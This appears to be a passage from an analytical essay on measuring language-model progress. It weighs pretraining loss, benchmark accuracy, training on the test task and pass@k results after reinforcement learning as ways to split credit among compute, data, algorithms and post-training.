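Even among base models, two losses are comparable only under narrow conditions. The formula averages over tokens, and developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign a paragraph the same probability, so each has a total loss of 60. If one tokenizer splits the paragraph into 20 tokens and the other into 25, the first model has a loss of 3.0 per token and a perplexity of about 20, while the second has a loss of 2.4 and a perplexity of about 11. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference, but many published figures are per token.

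*Algorithmic progress in language models* combines results obtained with different tokenizers and different ways of preparing the text. The authors point out that researchers may have moved over the years towards choices that give better scores, which would look like algorithmic progress. They think the measured improvements are too large to be explained this way, and their main results changed little when they accounted for differences in tokenization.

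Losses are even harder to compare when the text changes. A developer who trains on cleaner data may report a lower loss simply because clean text is easier to predict, or a higher one because the repetitive, easily predicted pages are gone. Researchers can score both models on a third text, such as Wikipedia, but the model with the lower loss may just be the one whose training data was more like Wikipedia. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calls perplexity "dataset-relative" for this reason and includes no experiments of its own on data.

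This gap is serious if Epoch AI is right that better data, rather than better algorithms, may explain most software progress. Developers now choose and write training text with particular tasks in mind. Adding a few billion tokens of worked mathematics would raise a model's score on a mathematics test but might barely lower its average loss over web pages.

### Equal loss and equal ability

The best defence of loss is that it predicts what a model can do. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 English and Chinese tasks. Models with equal loss did equally well, whether they were small and trained on a lot of data or large and trained on less. For the three models trained on the most text (1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters),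 the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and −0.804 on MMLU. Most of the published results for Meta's LLaMA models fitted the pattern too.

On MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two sets of mathematics problems, models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and improved steadily after that. An analyst using MMLU would give no credit to the compute spent before that point, although the later gains depended on it.

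Du and colleagues used one corpus, one tokenizer and one architecture in all their own runs, and varied only model size and the amount of data, which together determine compute. Their results are good evidence that loss can stand in for task performance when a developer scales up a fixed recipe, but attribution requires comparing different recipes.

Du and colleagues also explain why pretraining loss might not predict performance on a particular task. The probability that a model gives the right answer to a question is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its total loss on that answer. But pretraining loss is an average over every kind of document in the corpus, so two models can have the same average while one is better at mathematics and the other at recipes.

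*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) had already found such breaks with the architecture family held fixed. Larger models did better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, and accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling. For an artificial language, a lookup table built to have a perfect pretraining loss did worse on one task than every normally trained transformer in the comparison. The model-size result contradicts Du and colleagues. A likely reason is that the 2022 paper studied models whose loss had converged, while large language models usually stop training with their loss still falling.

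More recent work has found failures in ordinary training runs:

- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide, shallow network with a narrow, deep one after training on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide one had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks.
- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varies weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. A one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model had its lowest loss of the three settings, 2.6088, with weak decay. With stronger decay the losses were 2.6208 and 2.7064, yet both of those models did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.
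- *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) reports a loss gap of 0.017 between two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, on a model with 130 million parameters. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 41.7 and 42.0 percent, which is no real difference.

The last result is weak evidence against loss as a capability measure, because models that small often score close to chance. In a much larger comparison of the same two optimisers, loss and accuracy ranked the settings in the same order. *No Second Run* (2026), an account by the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI of training a 30-billion-parameter model, describes pilot runs of about 600 billion tokens. With AdamW for the whole network, the loss was 1.768 and the average benchmark score was 45.6. Using Muon for part of the network gave 1.746 and 47.9, and using it for more of the network gave 1.737 and 48.3. The team ran each setting only once.

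Loss is therefore a good guide within one recipe, and often a decent one between similar recipes. It is least reliable for small differences and for changes in architecture or training settings. The weight decay result matters most here, because the model with stronger decay had higher loss but was the better starting point for post-training.

### Headroom for post-training

*No Second Run* argues that pretraining should aim for headroom, meaning how much post-training can get out of the base model. It warns that a developer can raise a base model's scores in ways that reduce its headroom, for example by adding instruction data too early or letting the model's outputs become too uniform for reinforcement learning to work with.

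To measure headroom, the team took checkpoints, saved copies of the model from different points in pretraining, and gave them the same light fine-tuning on 6.33 billion tokens. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, the base model's average benchmark score stayed around 65. After fine-tuning, the 11.5-trillion-token checkpoint scored 72.9 and the 8.1-trillion-token checkpoint scored 70.5. Both had the same fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from the extra pretraining, though it had not shown up in the base scores. Fine-tuning also changed the ranking of checkpoints in this later part of the run, where the rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was only 0.44.

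These results concern benchmark scores of base models, so they are only indirect evidence about loss. The two sets of scores also come from different benchmarks. The team didn't repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, so small differences between checkpoints may be noise.

For comparisons between different base models, the paper proposes a measure called learning aptitude. The score after fine-tuning on an amount of data n follows roughly

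s = s₀ + m × log₁₀(n/n₀)

where s₀ is the score at the first measurement, after n₀, and m is the number of points gained for every tenfold increase in data. A model with a low start and a steep slope can overtake one with a high start. The paper illustrates this with a made-up chart in which the model that starts lowest reaches the target score with about 15 times less post-training data than the baseline.

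That figure of 15 is only an illustration, and the measured case is less dramatic. On BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions, the team's model started at 31.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B at 40.0. The team's model gained 8.6 points per tenfold increase in fine-tuning steps, compared with 3.3 for Qwen3. It led at every shared checkpoint from step 697 and finished at 48.7 to Qwen3's 46.3. Ranking the models by their first scores would have put them in the wrong final order, though the final gap was only 2.4 points.

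Measuring a checkpoint's pass@k before reinforcement learning may be a way to estimate headroom with less compute. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early checkpoints and found that those with higher pass@k beforehand generally had higher pass@k afterwards. Pretraining loss may provide some of the same information, as Rush's report on Composer 2 linked lower loss to better results from reinforcement learning.

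Headroom shows pretraining's contribution to later usefulness, but it doesn't cleanly separate that contribution from those of data and post-training. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, the team's model scored 27.0 after 30 steps of fine-tuning, while Qwen3 scored 0. By step 1,922 the scores were 43.4 and 8.8. The team had included records of agents solving programming tasks in the last stage of pretraining, so its model had probably learned part of what models normally learn in post-training. Its lead could count as a gain from pretraining, from better data, or from post-training done early.

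## Accuracy on individual benchmarks

Benchmark accuracy is closer than pretraining loss to what people want from a model, and it can also reflect gains from post-training. Those gains are large on some tests and almost zero on others, so the division of credit among compute, algorithms and post-training depends on the benchmark. On some tests, much of the apparent progress comes from practice at the kind of question in the test.

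### Six benchmarks at the same compute

The broadest evidence comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). Zhang, Jin and colleagues studied what score a developer can expect after post-training from a given amount of pretraining compute. They used results for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. The researchers themselves tested over 2,000 of the models.

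Many of these models share a base. The leaderboard data include more than 600 post-trained variants of Meta's Llama 3 8B alone. For each variant, the researchers recorded its score and the pretraining compute of its base model, leaving out any compute spent on post-training. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of the scores:

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz), with z = log₁₀ C

C is pretraining compute, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the curve rises from a floor of y₀ towards a ceiling of y₀ + L as compute grows. Zhang and colleagues call this curve a capability boundary. They preferred the 98th percentile to the best score because a single odd model can determine the best score. For example, one variant of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83 percent on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, while the next best variant of the same base scored 36 percent.

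The table gives the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Gain from post-training | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% | Large | Rose early on |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard contest mathematics | 53.9% | Large | Kept rising |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Small | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56.3% | Small | Stable |
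| MuSR | Reasoning about short stories | 53.5% | Small | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Small | Stable |

Zhang and colleagues compared the official base models with the boundary to see what post-training contributes. The base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, and the pattern was similar at every level of compute in the data. An analyst testing the same models would therefore give nearly all the credit to pretraining if they used MMLU-Pro, but a large share to post-training if they used IFEval.

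The likely reason is that the benchmarks test different things. MMLU-Pro mostly requires facts, which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, and post-training datasets are too small to add many more. IFEval requires following instructions, such as writing an answer of a certain length. A base model may be able to write such an answer, but it was trained to continue text, and in text a request isn't always followed by a response that fulfills it.

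The comparison somewhat overstates what post-training typically adds, because the boundary represents the top 2 percent of many post-training attempts, while each base model has only one score. The gap measures what post-training can add when it goes well.

### Changes over time

If the boundary does not move over time, better data and better post-training have not raised the score attainable with a given amount of compute. Zhang and colleagues tested this by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to the models from one period and tested it on those from the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On MATH Level 5, too many newer models scored above it. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, in the earliest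 comparison.

So on four of the six tests, further gains in this period would be credited almost entirely to compute. The periods cover less than a year of clearly dated change, but the old curves also mostly fit the additional models, some released as late as March 2026. Mathematics was again the main exception.

The results differ when the number of parameters is held fixed. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the attainable score of a model with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of the period their data cover. It rose from 3 to 94 percent on MATH Level 5 and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro rise can still be consistent with a stable boundary, because developers now train small models on far more text. Llama 2 7B was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, so the newer model used more than eight times the compute at nearly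 the same size. Much of the apparent improvement in software at a fixed size therefore probably comes from extra compute.

This can't be the whole explanation in mathematics, because the boundary also rose at fixed compute. But the rise came mainly among models with a lot of pretraining compute, and smaller models showed little sign of improvement. The newer methods apparently needed a strong base model, so some of the credit belongs to compute and post-training together.

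Zhang and colleagues also fitted curves to leading commercial models, for which they had fewer results. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, clearly rose with training compute, but they found no such pattern on MATH Level 5 or a mock AIME, an American mathematics contest. An analyst comparing only those models would give compute no credit for their differences in mathematics. That conclusion wouldn't apply to models in general, because a model trained with very little compute can't do contest mathematics at all.

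### From points to compute

A gap in points doesn't measure how much compute the post-training was worth. To measure that, an analyst would need a second curve, b(z), for the base models. The compute-equivalent gain at z is then 10^(z′ − z), where b(z′) = q(z). For IFEval at 10²⁴ FLOP, this means finding the compute at which a base model would score 82.8 percent.

This calculation can't be done from the published data, because Zhang and colleagues plot the base-model scores but don't print their values or the constants of the fitted curves. Even with those numbers, the calculation might not give a clear answer. Base models with more compute often scored lower than base models with less, so a given score can correspond to several amounts of compute. And if the base curve levels off below 82.8 percent, the gain has no finite value.

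Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains from results that other researchers had published by 2023. For most of the enhancements they surveyed, matching the improvement on the relevant benchmark would take more than five times as much training compute, and for some it would take more than 20 times as much. The table lists some of these enhancements.

| Enhancement | Benchmark | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost |
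|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | over 26 | 5 to 50 times the running cost |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Many benchmarks | over 9 | 10 times the running cost |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | over 26 | 200 times the running cost |
| An agent program called LATS | HumanEval | over 10 | About 80 times the running cost |
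| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | A range of benchmarks | about 10 | 2.5% of training compute |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | Science and engineering | about 5 | 10% of training compute |
| The same fine-tuning | Mathematics | over 67 | 10% of training compute |

The last two rows describe one enhancement on two kinds of test. The larger gain, which is a lower bound, is at least 13 times the smaller. When the model in the original study also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the gain in mathematics rose above 2,000, while the gain on the science tests was above 6.

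Davidson and colleagues say that confounding factors affect some of the comparisons and that they don't have high confidence in any single estimate, though they think the estimates are informative taken together. Selection probably affects the estimates too, because researchers who invent an enhancement tend to test it where they expect it to help. The figures also predate the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, so they can't be used to estimate what that kind of post-training is worth.

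Another approach is to compare two models trained with about the same amount of compute. Epoch AI does this with GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU. Epoch AI converts this gap into a difference in compute using the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, and estimates software progress of about 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Over a little more than five years, that compounds to roughly 40-fold to 4,000-fold.

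This total covers everything except training compute, including better algorithms, better data, post-training and the reasoning that gpt-oss-20b does before it answers. The comparison doesn't separate these factors, and it uses only one pair of models and one test. Trends in the compute needed to reach a fixed score use more models, but often only a handful, and Epoch AI notes that they have produced figures as absurd as 30,000-fold a year.

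There is no good measurement yet of how quickly post-training improves. Epoch AI says that no existing estimate of software progress fully captures these improvements, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for post-training. Epoch AI's essay on software progress gives its writer's best guess that software progress, including post-training, is about 10-fold a year. The 80 percent interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, and the writer adds that the guess could easily change.

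### Practice on the test's task

MMLU is a multiple-choice test. When GPT-3 was built, developers didn't prepare models for such tests, but many have since done so, deliberately or not. Some of the improvement on MMLU since GPT-3 may therefore reflect better test-taking.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines how much training on the test task matters. The term covers any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training. It differs from contamination, where the test questions themselves get into the training data. Developers train on the test task when they add instruction data to pretraining or rewrite web text as questions and answers, and less directly when they choose their data mixture by checking benchmark scores. The researchers don't regard any of this as cheating.

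They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention such practices. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score from guessing. Below the threshold c, models only guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, at equal compute. In an attribution, θ would be the credit given to better algorithms and data.

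Newer models' lead over older ones was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. The training used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot, many of them from chance level to more than ten points above it, while newer ones improved little. The lead on both tests fell to within half a point of zero.

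The newer models could have shown no significant lead because the fine-tuning settings happened to suit older models. But when the researchers searched for the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) for the newer models only, they still found no significant lead on MMLU. They also created the effect on purpose by fine-tuning copies of older models on the practice data, and compared these copies with the same models without that training.

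| Comparison | Lead before equal practice | Difference after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice, MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice, GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 |

Practice alone raised older models' accuracy by slightly more than newer models' lead over them. Practice is therefore enough to produce the lead, but this doesn't prove that it did so in the newer models, whose training data are mostly secret.

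The newer models' lead also depends on the format of the questions. In a cloze test, the researcher checks which full answer the model gives the highest probability, without showing it lettered options. On ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), which normally use this format, newer models had no significant lead. Rewriting the same questions as multiple choice produced leads of 12.0 and 11.4 points. Changing MMLU from multiple choice to cloze shrank the lead from 6.8 points to less than 1. The newer models seem to have become better at multiple choice without knowing much more. Contamination is a poor explanation, because memorised test questions would probably have helped in both formats.

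Unlike the IFEval figures, the experiment's results are enough to calculate the compute-equivalent gain from practice. Without practice, older models began to do better than guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a gain of about 23 times. This figure applies only near the level of guessing, and could be quite different for models that already score well. At about 300 tokens a question, the practice used about 19 million tokens. The Pythia models in the study were pretrained on 300 billion tokens, so for them the practice took less than 0.01% of the training compute.

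### What remained of the newer models' advantage

The newer models still had a small advantage by another measure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a line through the best scores at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all models, and measured the area between the two lines. When all the models had equal practice, that area fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Using the raw scores would therefore have overstated progress per unit of compute by a factor of five or six.

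Accuracy at equal training compute leaves out another gain, which is lower running costs. Many of the newer models are small for the amount of text their developers used, which makes them cheaper to run but uses training compute inefficiently. They still matched the older models. Llama 3 8B came close to Llama 2 70B with similar training compute and about a ninth of the parameters. Some improvement in data or algorithms may have made up for the inefficiency, so users got lower running costs without losing much accuracy.

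These results assume that the gains from practice have a limit and that every model reached it. If the newer models could have gained more from further practice, the comparison was unfair to them. The researchers point out that older models caught up, which suggests the amount of practice was sufficient. They also report similar findings for five harder benchmarks and for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. But all the models predate the first reasoning models, whose developers used a much more intensive kind of post-training.

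### The same adjustment with reinforcement learning

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) extended the idea to models trained to reason. Supervised practice works badly for these models because the result depends on whose worked solutions the model imitates. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by over 16 points depending on which dataset the examples came from.

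Their alternative has two steps:

1. The model practises on a single problem with a known answer, using reinforcement learning, until it has learned what form an answer should take.
2. The model answers the benchmark's own questions many times. Reinforcement learning rewards whichever answers agree with the majority, so the researchers don't need the correct ones.

Wang and Heckel checked whether training on the benchmark's questions caused overfitting. They used half of MATH500 for the second step and tested on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

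They applied the method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models went through the two steps, the lead nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. For a version of Llama 3.2 3B, most of the narrowing came from the base model's gain. Its score on MATH500 rose from 0.6 to 40.5 percent, while that of a fine-tuned version called Oat-Zero fell from 50.0 to 46.3 percent, which cut the lead from 49.4 points to 5.8.

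The scores before alignment come from the original papers, but Wang and Heckel measured the scores after alignment themselves. Different test conditions could therefore explain part of Oat-Zero's drop and some of the narrowing elsewhere. The rise from 0.6 to 40.5 percent is much too large to explain this way. A model can't learn that much mathematics from one solved problem and a set of questions without answers, so most of the ability must already have been in the base model.

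One group of models, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, kept a consistent lead after alignment. They had learned to imitate the reasoning of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel take their lead as a sign that distillation can add reasoning ability that the base model lacked. The lead might have been larger if the tests had not capped answers at 3,072 tokens, since these models tend to write long answers.

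### Whether task practice is an artefact

Both studies show that a small amount of practice can replace much of what looked like progress, though that progress may still have been real. Wang and Heckel's alignment is reinforcement learning on a base model, which makes it post-training by any ordinary definition. They found that a small amount of it could match a more elaborate recipe. This counts against giving much credit to the particular recipe, but it still took some post-training to raise the base model's accuracy from 0.6 to 40.5 percent.

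Whether the effect of practice counts as an artefact depends on what the score is meant to measure. If MMLU is a test of knowledge, the newer models' lead was mostly an artefact, because it disappeared when the researchers tested the same knowledge in another format. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because its practice set contained 600,000 worked mathematics problems, which presumably teach a model some mathematics as well as the expected form of the answer. Giving the models equal practice removes the effects of both from the comparison.

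A medical benchmark in Wang and Heckel's study shows why the differences in task familiarity that alignment removes can matter to users. In the benchmark, a model must diagnose a patient from their history, examination results and scans. Google's Gemma-3-1B got 21.9 percent right before alignment, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3 percent after. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, went from 69.4 to 86 percent. The researchers reasonably conclude that the first scores underestimated what the models could do. But a hospital that installed the unaligned Gemma would get the model that scored 21.9 percent, and its unfamiliarity with the task would be a defect for that hospital.

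The two kinds of score suit different attributions. Accuracy after equal practice roughly measures a base model's potential after adaptation, so it is the better choice for asking whether a new architecture or dataset made pretraining more productive. It can't show how much post-training contributed to a finished product, because the practice is itself a form of post-training given to every model. The ordinary score is better for that purpose, provided the test resembles the work the model will do. Practice at multiple-choice questions, for example, doesn't help someone much if they will never ask the model one.

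In some important areas, analysts may have only the ordinary score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that suitable practice data can be expensive or unavailable, and that correcting for a developer's training on proprietary task data would be difficult. Wang and Heckel's method doesn't need a dataset, but it relies on majority votes, which don't work well for code because two correct programs can look completely different. They haven't yet tried it on tasks that an agent completes over many steps.

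## One attempt or many attempts

Changing how many attempts each model gets at each problem can reverse an attribution, even when the benchmark and the models stay the same. Reinforcement learning often accounts for most of a reasoning model's score when the model gets one attempt, but its contribution is often small and sometimes negative when the model gets hundreds.

### How pass@k works

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

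pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers don't know p, and drawing exactly k answers to look for a success gives a noisy estimate. The standard method, which Mark Chen and colleagues introduced for computer code in 2021, is to draw a larger number of answers n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) ÷ (n choose k)

Here "n choose k" is the number of sets of k answers that can be drawn from the n. The fraction is the share of those sets with no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78 percent. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

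Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and a base model solves each one with probability 0.05 per attempt. Post-training raises that probability to 0.9 on 60 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Post-trained model | Effect of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% | +49 points |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60% | −0.3 points |
| 100 | 99% | 60% | −39 points |

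Post-training accounts for 49 of the 54 points (91 percent) when the model gets one attempt, but with 100 attempts the base model can solve nearly everything, and post-training makes the result much worse.

On any single problem, the model with the higher p leads at every k. The reversal happens because the benchmark averages over problems that post-training helped and others that it hurt. At k = 1, the large gains on 60 problems outweigh the small losses on 40. At k = 100, a problem with p = 0.05 adds almost as much to the score as one with p = 0.9, so the losses on the 40 problems outweigh the gains on the other 60. The two results rank the models in opposite orders, so no change of units can reconcile them.

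### Does reinforcement learning extend a model's reach?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in real models. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Most of their base models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They compared models before and after this training on six mathematics benchmarks, three coding benchmarks and two that combine mathematics with images. On some tests they raised k as high as 1,024.

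The trained models did better with one attempt (k = 1), but their base models generally overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

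Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 contest problems from Omni-MATH. The table shows the model's percentage scores on MATH500 and on Omni-MATH problems held out from training.

| | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
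| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 450 steps, reinforcement learning accounted for 64 percent of the Omni-MATH score at one attempt but had lowered the score at 256 attempts by 5 points. The loss took time to appear, and after 150 steps the model was still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. Three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms the researchers compared finished a fraction of a point above the base model on the held-out Omni-MATH problems at 256 attempts. This result fits better with reinforcement learning adding almost nothing at many attempts than with it always lowering the score.

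The finding also doesn't cover all post-training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored clearly higher than its base model at every number of attempts tested. For code and images, the starting models had already had some post-training, so those comparisons measure only what reinforcement learning added.

### Lucky guesses and cut-off answers

At large k, a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning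 stayed ahead of its base model up to k = 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025, although the base model had caught up on ordinary pass@k.

This is a good objection to the AIME results, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. Wen and colleagues found much less difference on two easier benchmarks and no improvement on Minerva. They relied on another language model to judge the reasoning, although they ran it several times on each answer and checked some of its hardest decisions by hand. Yue and colleagues had read solutions themselves, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that a base model solved. They also saw similar curves for code, where a program has to pass a set of tests, so a lucky guess is very unlikely.

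Many published crossings may also be noise. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, required statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at some small k and behind at some larger k on the same problems. Of nine public models tested at the usual limits on answer length, only one met this standard, and none did after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine.

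Length limits matter because an unfinished answer counts as wrong, and models tend to write longer answers before reinforcement learning than after it. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one starting model ran out of space on 31 percent of its answers, compared with 12 percent for its trained version, DeepScaleR, and the two models' curves didn't cross. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, few answers were cut off, and the curves did cross, with statistical support. The tighter limit had made reinforcement learning look better than it was in this comparison.

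Yang then used 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit and 128 answers to each. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model at a k somewhere between 11 and 63. The results did not support a loss for two models with 7 billion parameters. In separate training runs from one small base model, all four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

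Yang's explanation for the crossings resembles the invented example. Before training, the model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Reinforcement learning helped with hard problems on average, but on 2 to 3 percent of the problems that the starting model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. These problems accounted for the whole loss at large k.

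### Longer and better-designed training

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add something new comes from tasks that the starting model can't do at all. For *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues invented a programming language for sorting robots in a puzzle game, so that no model could have seen solutions in its training data. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. That is at least 12,800 failures, so its average success rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000. After reinforcement learning, it solved all 100 problems.

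Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on this task because the model never succeeded, so it never earned a reward. Sun and colleagues first rewarded programs for each test case they passed, and later switched to rewarding complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems, and then its success rate rose sharply. A researcher who had stopped after 400 steps would have concluded that the task was out of reach.

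But longer training doesn't guarantee wider reach. In Yue and colleagues' own run, more steps lowered the score at k = 256. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, which ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, as expanding what a model could do on letter puzzles. Yet Yang found that the ProRL model was one of the two that fell behind on competition mathematics. The same training may extend a model's reach on one kind of task and shrink it on another.

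Other work supports different parts of the reply:

- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K.
- *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that searches for information. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, its average best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's in sixteen. But sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal a crossing, since many of those in mathematics came later.
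- Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over five starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In each round, they first showed the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond its limit. The gain therefore belongs partly to the teacher.

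*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results by asking what the model can do before reinforcement learning starts. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training can make them more frequent. If it has all the separate skills but never combines them successfully, it may get no reward to learn from. In Qu's experiments, some small models mastered every separate step but didn't improve until a modest number of worked examples made complete solutions possible. If the skills are missing, the model needs other training first. On this account, the share of credit for reinforcement learning depends on the base model and the task, so there is no general figure.

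### Dividing a compute budget

Pass@1 and pass@k respond to different inputs, so a developer's choice between them can also change how much to spend on pretraining and on post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in chess, where it was feasible to vary both stages and check every move.

The researchers pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of working through possible continuations, and applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move of the solution right. For four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, they started reinforcement learning from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, to see which split of a given compute budget between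 pretraining and reinforcement learning gave the best result.

For pass@1, the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5 percent to 32 percent for the 20-million-parameter model. At small budgets, much of the reinforcement learning was wasted because the starting model was weak. At larger budgets, further pretraining brought diminishing returns.

pass@16 gave a different answer. In the larger models it hardly changed during reinforcement learning, and sometimes fell slightly, so spending the same compute on more pretraining could do more good. A developer who wanted the right move on the first try would therefore move money into reinforcement learning, while one who could use sixteen tries would often keep it in pretraining.

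Shen and colleagues fitted the results for pass@1 with this equation:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the points gained from each tenfold increase in C_RL. The value of f was higher when loss was lower, and g was higher with more pretraining tokens. Pretraining therefore also raised the return on reinforcement learning, so the two inputs are partly complementary and it is hard to divide the credit between them.

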